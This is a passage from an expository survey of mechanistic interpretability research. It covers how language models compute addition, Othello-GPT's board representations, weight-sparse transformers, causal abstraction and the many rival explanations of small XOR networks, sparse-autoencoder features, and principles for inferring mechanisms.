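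Many of these neurons respond to a pattern a person can name. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and the answer comes from their combined effect rather than from any single neuron. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. The match could be loose, because an overlap of just over 60% between the prompts that activated the neuron and the prompts that fit the pattern was enough.

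Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on the prompts covered by that type's rule, and by less on other prompts. The model still answered many of the covered prompts correctly because other rules also apply to each one. Removing neurons from several of the relevant types at once lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from irrelevant types. In versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, the rules were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest stage the team examined, and they developed gradually from there. The team found no sign of a general method replacing an earlier one, which is what happens in grokking.

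Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They acknowledge that they chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people recognise. They also note that these models read a number like 226 as one token, and that a model reading single digits might add differently.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B as well, along with Llama3.1-8B. They tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. They began with how the models represent a number a, and found that a short list of functions describes it well:

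a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first entry places the numbers along a line, and each period T adds a circle. A line and one circle together make a helix, so the whole shape is called a generalised helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, they ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the representation of the right one. Patching in the real activations raised the correct answer's score by 8.34 at the best layer. The helix, which uses nine functions, raised it by 7.21, and the best general-purpose summary of the same size raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

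Addition then works as in the clock method, by adding angles. For 36 + 59, the four dials give:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The line separates 95 from 195. If the last dial, which has period 100, were perfectly precise, it would determine the final two digits by itself. But 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the dial with period 10.

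In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The evidence for these stages is good, but it doesn't show how the MLPs carry out the central step of combining the two helices into one. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities to combine the angles, but say they could not isolate this computation. The helix also doesn't fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers, because it did worse than the general-purpose summary on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5.

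### Tracing 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. A companion paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explains the method and gives more detail on addition. In their account, the sum 36 + 59 follows two main paths:

- Rough size: features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate one for "the sum is near 92".
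- Last digit: features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate one that responds to that pair of endings, which in turn activates "the sum ends in 5".

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Nothing has to be carried, because the rough sum already includes the extra ten.

The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain why such a step is necessary. Before its threshold is applied, a feature that takes its input directly from the two numbers adds a separate contribution from each. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is active for both of the first pair, it must also be active for at least one of the second pair, neither of which equals 5. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and an intermediate layer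 must first detect particular combinations.

The team tested the paths by altering features in Haiku itself. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough size mostly intact. The model then gave 98 with high confidence, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91, so the account isn't exact.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, its reply described the school method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. They also traced how it computed 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before, with no carrying. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add in a different way. A model's account of its own method can therefore be fluent but wrong, even for a two-digit sum.

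The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text that looks nothing like a sum. In a list of references, Haiku has to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so volume 36 dates from 36 + 1959 = 1995. Replacing the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This reuse is evidence for the simplicity claim, since one part helps to explain behaviour in many unrelated contexts.

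### What a replacement model leaves out

This account is based on attribution graphs, which show how strongly each active feature influenced other features and the output on one prompt. The graphs describe a "replacement model" rather than Haiku itself. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features and put it in place of Haiku's MLPs. A cross-layer transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder, and it learns to reproduce what a model's MLPs do.

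In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, though the test left out easy cases. In Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction of the MLP outputs had a normalised error of 21.7%. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add back the missing amounts as "error nodes", which influence other features but have no interpretation. They also fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the agreement is no evidence that both models reach the output in the same way.

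A better test is to disturb both models in the same way and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graph shown to readers is also pruned, typically to a tenth of the nodes, and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

Fixing the attention patterns can remove the most important part of an explanation. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the graph will show that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It won't show how an induction head came to attend to that earlier position. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from the successes. The interventions in the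 original model make the addition account more credible than the graphs alone would.

### One computation or three

Both of the first two studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in networks can't explain their disagreement, as it can for the clock and the pizza. But much of the disagreement disappears when one applies both descriptions to a single neuron. Suppose that a neuron's input follows the wave cos(2π(s − 5)/10), where s is the sum. The wave equals 1 when s ends in 5 and is at most 0.81 otherwise. If the neuron is active only above 0.9, it responds to exactly the sums that end in 5. One team would classify it as a heuristic and the other as part of a dial with period 10.

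Ameisen and colleagues similarly regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the clock method. They also found features that waves don't describe well, such as one for numbers that start with 95. They call the heuristics a "graph" rather than a "bag" because the rules feed into one another in a definite order, from properties of the two numbers to properties of their sum.

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, a follow-up by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), found both kinds of structure in the same neurons. The team asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. It does this rather than move six steps round a circle, even though it represents the months on one. When the team patched the intermediate result into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14 (or, oddly, 114).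 They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer 18 MLP, which the model also uses for weekdays, hours and plain sums. Different groups of these neurons compute the sum for different periods, such as 2, 5 or 10.

The three accounts mostly describe one kind of computation at different levels: how the model represents numbers, what individual neurons respond to, and how the results combine. But the unused circle of months shows that a model can contain a neat representation without calculating with it. Researchers also still disagree about how orderly the process is. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that there is still no unified understanding. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models represent the carry as a continuous quantity and round it, imperfectly, to a digit, which differs from both a lookup table and the school method.

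### How long the explanation is

All of these studies support the component claim well. When researchers altered particular neurons or features, the answers changed, often as they had predicted. Whether the simplicity claim is equally well supported depends on which part of the explanation one measures.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's explanation can be summarised in one sentence: numbers lie on a helix, and the model adds the angles. To reproduce what GPT-J's neurons do, however, they had to fit a separate formula to each of the 4,587 most important ones. Each formula has a linear term and four waves for each of a, b and a + b, which comes to 27 adjustable numbers per neuron and about 124,000 in total. The formulas gave only about 75% of the performance that the neurons' real inputs gave, whereas the same kind of replacement barely affected the modular addition network's performance. The neuron-level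 explanation is far shorter than the model's 6 billion weights but longer than a table of all the sums in the experiment, which has 10,000 entries. Nobody was trying to make the explanation as short as possible, though, and a better fit might share numbers between neurons.

A large set of rules can still have a short explanation. A table of last digits has 100 entries, but "add the last digits and drop the ten" generates all of them. If most of a model's heuristics followed a few such patterns, a description of the patterns could replace the list. The simplicity claim fails only for heuristics that follow no pattern, and the missing 25% of performance suggests that these make up a substantial share in GPT-J.

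The intelligibility claim also holds only in part. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 is easy to understand, but it is much harder to predict how hundreds of such neurons will combine. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail on prompts to which too few rules apply, but on average more rules applied to the prompts it got wrong than to those it got right. The neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was only slightly weaker when the model was wrong, too small a difference to predict which sums it will fail on.

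The account of how the model adds months helps explain its mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B usually fails on questions such as what month is twenty months after October, yet patching showed that it had the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of the cases tested. The mistake therefore often comes later, when the model converts the sum into a month.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, think that people should stop expecting one mechanism behind each ability. They compare a language model to a jury that works in relays, where each panel reads the notes left by earlier panels and adds its own. Some notes are good and some are bad, and the final verdict depends on no particular juror. They propose that a model understands something when sound circuits reliably activate and control the output. This standard requires the component claim but not the simplicity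 claim. It would be hard to apply to a large bag of rules, however, because someone would have to check which rules are sound and which control the output on a given input.

### A board made of rules

The same question arises for the board game Othello, a task with more structure than addition. Players place discs on a 64-square grid. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions. Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves in random games, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two ways the network could do this, by exploiting superficial statistics or by keeping track of the board.

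Li and colleagues found in 2023 that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square from the network's activations, and when they changed the activations, the predicted moves changed too. Their successful probes were non-linear. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, showed that linear probes are enough if they label discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than by colour. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models trained on the game and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board's layout.

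*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a report by another group, argues that the network probably updates its board through many independent rules, each working out a small part of the board, rather than through a compact procedure. For example, one rule might be that if a player has just moved to A4 and already holds D4, and the opponent holds B4 and C4, then B4 changes hands. The group could not rule out that the network also has a compact algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) combines the two ideas by looking for neurons that decision trees can describe, in a network that first updates the board and then works out the legal moves.

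The network can have a board model and also be a bag of heuristics, because it can use the heuristics to compute the board it represents. The board model gives a short explanation of why the predicted moves are nearly always legal. Explaining how the network keeps track of the board, or why it occasionally gets a square wrong, would require describing the heuristics.

A commenter on the report suggested that a bag of heuristics may be close to the best this architecture can do. An ordinary program would use a loop to check every line through the new disc. A transformer has no loop within a single prediction, so it may need a separate copy of the check for each line. The copies take up a lot of space in the weights, but the explanation can stay short because "check every line" describes them all. The simplicity claim would then hold for Othello-GPT to the extent that its rules are such copies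 rather than unrelated shortcuts.

### Whether training causes the tangle

A defender of the simplicity claim can reply that addition and Othello have short rules, so any complexity in the networks' mechanisms must come from how the networks were built and trained. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) supports this reply for arithmetic. A small transformer trained only on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer, learned an explicit carry and stored it at the space. According to the paper, this doesn't contradict the findings about heuristics in large language models, because those models' training data never forced them to carry systematically.

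In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to discourage transformers from spreading one concept over many neurons. They trained the models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, so each neuron could have only a few connections. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well, both in a sparse model and in an ordinary, "dense" model that was equally good at predicting code. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average.

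The circuit for closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, single or double, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another records its kind, and an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies its kind from the second. Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a related method.

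These circuits satisfy all four claims about as well as the modular addition network does, and in models that have learned much more. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many single weights also have an identifiable role, far more than in dense models. But the tasks are simple. Gao and colleagues analysed three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked easy, and each still took a researcher about a day.

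The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to use, and at a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. The tangle therefore seems to be partly a result of efficiency, because a dense network can do more with the same computation when its parts each do several jobs. If so, training does cause the tangle, but developers who want the most capable model for their money have a reason to keep it.

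A simple sparse model also doesn't automatically explain a dense one that behaves the same way. Gao and colleagues began to address this by training sparse models together with bridges, which translate between their activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They hope to scale up the method, but say that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

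## Small networks with several rival explanations

Some explanations of how language models add were long, and others had gaps. Very small networks can have the opposite problem of far too many short explanations. The three rival accounts of networks that combine rearrangements were a mild case. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that a computer could check the candidate explanations one by one. For a network with six hidden neurons, more than 45,000 candidates passed tests that researchers in the field commonly use.

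Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can single out one set of values for its parameters. Méloux and colleagues extend the term to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only candidate that passes the accepted tests. The principle of sufficient reason doesn't guarantee identifiability, because it requires at least one sufficient reason for each fact but allows more than one.

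### Two recipes for one function

The six-neuron network computes XOR, a function that answers yes when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. There are at least two recipes for it:

- The "not-both" recipe works out "A or B" and "A and B", and answers yes if "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false.
- The "one-sided" recipe works out "A without B" and "B without A", and answers yes if either is true.

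Both recipes give the right answer for all four possible inputs, so nobody can tell from a network's answers which one it uses. To explain the network mechanistically, researchers have to identify the recipe and the neurons that hold its intermediate results.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies for explaining a network's behaviour. In "where-then-what", researchers look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. Nikankin and colleagues did this when they located the neurons that do arithmetic in Llama3-8B and then looked at what each one responds to. In "what-then-where", researchers start with an algorithm and search the network for states that behave like its intermediate results. This requires a standard for when a network counts as running an algorithm, usually causal abstraction.

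### Causal abstraction, worked by hand

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's states under which matching interventions always have matching results. In symbols,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates states. Changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating and then changing the algorithm.

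One hand-built network for XOR has two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(A + B) and h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1), and outputs yes if the score h₁ − 2h₂ is above ½.

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

To test the not-both recipe, we count "A or B" as true when h₁ is above ½, and "A and B" as true when h₂ is above ½. We then run the network with both inputs on, but overwrite h₂ with the value it has when only B is on, which is 0. The score becomes 2 − 0 = 2, so the network outputs yes. The matching change in the recipe makes "A and B" false and leaves "A or B" true, so the recipe also outputs yes. Each of the two hidden neurons allows 16 such swaps, because there are four inputs to start from and four to copy from. The network and the recipe agree on all 32 swaps, so the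 interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps on which they agree, is 100%.

The one-sided recipe fails the test because its intermediate results must differ between "only A is on" and "only B is on", but the hidden neurons are in the same state, (1, 0), in both cases. No translation of that state can recover the difference, so the test does rule out at least one explanation.

Trained networks seldom keep an intermediate result in a single dedicated neuron. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that takes two pairs of objects as input and classifies the pairs as alike if both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match this algorithm to any groups of neurons,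 but it fitted once they rotated the axes used to measure a layer's activations and made their swaps along the new axes. Geiger and colleagues propose that a network runs an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it, given a suitable class of translations. Whether a network runs a particular algorithm then depends largely on which translations are suitable.

### Counting the explanations

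Méloux and colleagues' XOR network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. For the where-then-what strategy, they ran every possible sub-network on its own and kept the 85 that made no mistakes. For each neuron in these circuits, they then listed every logic gate, such as "or" or "not both", that fitted the neuron's activations. The circuits allowed 45,543 complete readings in total, or about 536 each on average. For the what-then-where strategy, they tried only the two recipes above. They found 159 ways to place one or the other in the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each recipe.

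A second XOR network, which they describe in more detail, helps to explain why there are so many readings. One of its neurons computes "not both" if we draw the line between high and low activation near zero, but "neither" if we draw it at 0.32. The activation evidently drops in steps as more inputs come on. A neighbouring neuron allows the same two readings. In 12 of the 24 complete readings of one circuit, the first neuron computes "not both" and its neighbour "neither", and in the other 12 it is the other way round. Arguably both readings are wrong, since these neurons distinguish three cases and a logic gate has only two outputs. Describing each neuron as counting the inputs that are off would fit better, but the search allowed only logic gates. Some of the extra readings therefore come from that restriction rather than from the network.

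The two strategies also differ in strictness. In this second network, the where-then-what search produced 114,230 readings, which only had to fit the neurons' activations. The what-then-where search tested 56 formulas for XOR with swaps, and only four passed. All four are versions of the not-both recipe, and two of them differ only in whether a neuron's state means that "A or B" is true or that "neither" is false. So intervening ruled out most of the formulas here, although in the first network it did not even decide between the two basic recipes.

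Méloux and colleagues then trained many more networks while varying the conditions:

| Condition | Readings (where-then-what) | Placements (what-then-where) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers widened from 2 to 5 neurons | median rises from 38 to 910,000 | median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| More functions learned at once | fewer, up to four functions | fewer, up to four functions |
| Noise added to the training inputs | average rises from 107,000 to 285,000 | no clear change (about 10) |
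| Training continued to a lower error | fewer only when the error was still high | slightly fewer algorithms at the lowest errors |

Fewer than 2% of the networks of different widths had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one reading. Untrained networks that happened to compute a logic function also had several explanations, so imperfect training can't be the whole cause.

It's hard to say how far this carries over to large models. They have more room for rival explanations, but they also have to do many things at once. In the small networks, having to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four. Méloux and colleagues offer one piece of evidence from a bigger network, with over 100,000 weights, that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid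 circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could connect to each of these, so if the earlier layers contain one, the whole network contains at least 3,209.

### Any algorithm on almost any network

If the hand-built network is changed slightly, so that h₁ = ReLU(1.01A + B), the one-sided recipe now passes every swap, given a flexible enough translation. All four answers stay the same, but h₁ is 1.01 when only A is on and 1 when only B is on. Each input therefore produces a different hidden state, and the translation can identify the input from that state. Whenever the recipe should answer yes after a swap, the translation can set the hidden neurons to a state that makes the last layer answer yes, even if no real input produces that state. The recipe relies entirely on the difference between 1 and 1.01, which never affects the network's answer. A rotation could not make the recipe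 pass, because it would leave the states for A alone and B alone very close together.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the trick works in general. They allow the translation to begin with any reversible function of each layer's activations. Then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided that:

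- the possible inputs can be listed, as all texts can;
- every layer keeps different inputs apart;
- every layer has, for each possible output, some state that leads to it;
- the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order.

The theorem does not apply to the original hand-built network, because that network gives two different inputs the same internal representation. Real networks rarely do this. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random starting weights almost surely give every input a different representation, if one ignores rounding.

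The theorem covers only networks that already solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also experimented on networks that don't. They used language models of the Pythia family and sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right continuation is "Juana". Their candidate algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and outputs the other name. With a flexible translation, this algorithm fitted models of every size perfectly before any training, when their weights were still random. After training, it still fitted the two smallest models, which never learned the task, though less well. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, the fit was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to complete such sentences correctly only around step 3,000.

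In these cases the translation itself must have produced the fit. Linear translations, such as rotations, gave more sensible results. They came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and during training their fit roughly followed the model's performance.

The dilemma of the title is that researchers who allow only linear translations assume that networks store information linearly, while those who drop that assumption have no principled limit on which translations to allow. Geiger and colleagues note that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store them non-linearly, but know of no pretrained large language model in which anyone has found an intermediate result stored that way. Restricting the search to linear translations is therefore reasonable for now, but it relies on an assumption about how networks work that a successful fit can't confirm.

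### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a version of this argument in 1988, when he claimed that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that steps through a limited set of states. As *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out, his construction works by relabelling physical states after the fact. Suppose a rock warms slightly in the sun, so that it is in a new state every second. To make it run a machine that goes from X to Y and back to X, we call its state in the first and third seconds X and its state in the second Y. If such labelling is enough to implement a machine, saying that a brain or a chip computes something tells us nothing about it.

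David Chalmers replied that an implementation needs more structure. The states of a real computation have several components, each of which must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. This must also hold for what would have happened if a component had been different, which the labels on the rock don't specify. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* gives a related answer, that the molecules in a wall produce no independent outputs in response to different inputs.

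Causal abstraction looks like the kind of requirement Chalmers wanted, because it compares parts with parts and tests what happens when they change. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. They accept that the network implements all those algorithms in a minimal sense, because each translation lets someone control the network in its algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation explains much. We usually want to know what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried, or after further training, and a contrived translation doesn't help us predict either.

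Sutter and colleagues' results support this. When they fitted a translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it failed. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which Huang and colleagues used only linear translations and could predict how well models would handle variants of a task. For instance, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira. Roughly, the models succeeded when they applied their existing algorithm to the new input.

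Testing whether explanations generalise to new inputs is a good way to rule out contrived ones. XOR has only four possible inputs, so the test can rule out few of the 45,543 explanations.

### Features that depend on the dictionary

Causal abstraction does not specify which parts of a network an explanation should mention. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to identify those parts, and some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) described such features as canonical units, which would form a unique and complete list and could not be broken down into simpler features.

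They compared eight SAEs, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 directions, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. In a procedure called stitching, they copied a direction from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one then reconstructed the model's activations better. If it did, the smaller dictionary had been missing something. They found that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. For example, 657 of the 1,536 directions in one SAE had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768, including a direction for the phrase "make sure".

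A different fault of larger dictionaries is that they can replace separate features with combinations of them. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with two, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a feature for each combination and describe the same square with one. The SAE's training objective penalises active features, so it favours the larger dictionary, although its nine features contain no additional information.

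Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large one. The second SAE represented each direction as a combination of a few simpler ones. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's pieces picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the second SAE captured only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may well contain something that its pieces leave out.

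Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right, and advise researchers to choose one that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist. Their results support Williams and colleagues' doubts that there is a single true set of units.

Variation can come from the training run as well as from size. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) that individual features can differ between independently trained SAEs while the subspaces they occupy recur. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by combining certain directions. Different directions can describe the same subspace, just as one surveyor might map a field by distances north and east and another might map it by distances north-east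 and north-west. If the finding holds widely, the component claim can be true of a subspace without being true of any particular feature in it, and an explanation that depends on one feature from one training run is fragile.

### What would make one explanation right

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has only one "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structure it has learned, and they believe this is the correct target for explanations. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts also match the model's activations at each layer. Both recipes for XOR are behaviourally faithful to any network that computes XOR, but the one-sided recipe is not explanatorily faithful to the hand-built network.

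Ayonrinde and Jaburi base this on the "no miracles" argument for believing in scientific theories, for which Putnam is again the classic source. The argument is that scientific theories predict new observations so well that it would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice. A network that predicts new data well must have captured some of the real structure behind the data. And if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the network's activations layer by layer, including under interventions, it would be a miracle if the explanation didn't roughly match the ur-explanation.

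The second application is hard to reconcile with Méloux and colleagues' counts. When thousands of incompatible explanations pass a test, passing it is no miracle. The argument gets stronger as the tests get harder, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own example of an explanatorily faithful account, Nanda and colleagues' analysis of modular addition, passed much harder tests. Even so, the argument supports the view that a good explanation is close to something real in the network, but it does not show that only one explanation is.

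The full arithmetic trace matches every activation exactly and has no rivals. A shorter explanation has to leave things out, and different people can leave out different things. The simplicity claim is therefore in tension with the idea of a single right answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge something close to this when they argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want to do with the explanation.

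Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, lists virtues for comparing explanations that are all valid. It draws on four traditions in the philosophy of science. Bayesians value explanations that make the observations probable and were plausible to begin with. Thomas Kuhn's virtues include consistency, breadth, simplicity and fruitfulness for further research. David Deutsch wants explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that changing their details would spoil them. The fourth tradition values general laws.

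Deutsch's criterion is the most useful one for the XOR networks. If two neurons can swap the labels "not both" and "neither" and the explanation still passes every test, those labels are easy to vary and deserve little trust. Simplicity could not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is reason enough to dismiss a completely different explanation.

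They also consider whether uniqueness matters at all. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. This view has already come up in a dispute about activation patching. Makelov and colleagues warned that patching a subspace can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, which gives a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still let people predict and control the model's behaviour.

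The pragmatic view is persuasive when rival explanations agree about everything anyone will want to predict, as the two kinds of mechanics do. Explanations of a network are usually not guaranteed to agree in this way. Two translations can agree on every sentence that researchers used to fit them but disagree about a new name, and the pragmatist needs to know beforehand which to trust. An explanation that relies on a dormant pathway runs a similar risk, because it may stop working if the inputs change.

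### The Donkey Kong transistor

A successful intervention on a single part may also explain very little. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. It has about 3,500 transistors, and engineers know exactly how it works, so anyone could check the methods' findings.

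Jonas and Kording ran three video games on the chip, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and disabled one transistor at a time. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. A transistor is a switch that takes part in some basic operation, such as adding two binary digits, and the game fails without it because that game needs the operation. The usual reasoning about ablation would label some of these "Donkey Kong transistors", though nothing in them is specific to Donkey Kong. Such a transistor matters causally, but identifying it explains almost nothing about how the game works. Explaining that requires knowing about adders, registers and instructions, and about the game's program.

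Hu and colleagues describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. It is one of five principles they propose for drawing conclusions about mechanisms, which amount to the following advice:

1. Treat the choice of unit (neuron, feature, circuit or subspace) as a hypothesis, and check whether a neighbouring level explains the behaviour better.
2. Distinguish information that a network contains from information that it uses.
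3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
4. Once several parts have known roles, find out how they depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across training runs and conditions, and revise the choice of unit if necessary.

They add that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. For example, the effects of activation patching can change with how researchers corrupt the input.

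Their evidence for the third principle comes from brains as well as networks. A zebra finch's singing breaks down at once when researchers briefly silence a certain brain region, but it recovers after they destroy the region permanently. The sudden silencing disturbed other regions downstream, so its effect doesn't reliably show what the silenced region does. Similarly, when researchers ablate an attention head in a language model, later parts of the model can compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. An ablation therefore measures both the part's contribution and the rest of the system's reaction to losing it. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance which operation a part is supposed to perform, then predicting which later quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same.

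An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth principle. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the correct pattern. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. So each side can maintain this activity alone and restore it in the other, which no test of a single side could have shown.

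The fifth principle suggests dealing with a surplus of explanations differently, by looking for what they share. Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed much the same over training and across model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. Similarly, in Méloux and colleagues' second XOR network, the four formulas that passed the swap tests differ in their details but all use the not-both recipe, so that recipe is a safer conclusion than any one formula. In their first network, where the one-sided recipe also passed, the explanations share much less, and finding out how that network computes XOR will take a harder test.

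## Random circuits and the no-coincidence principle

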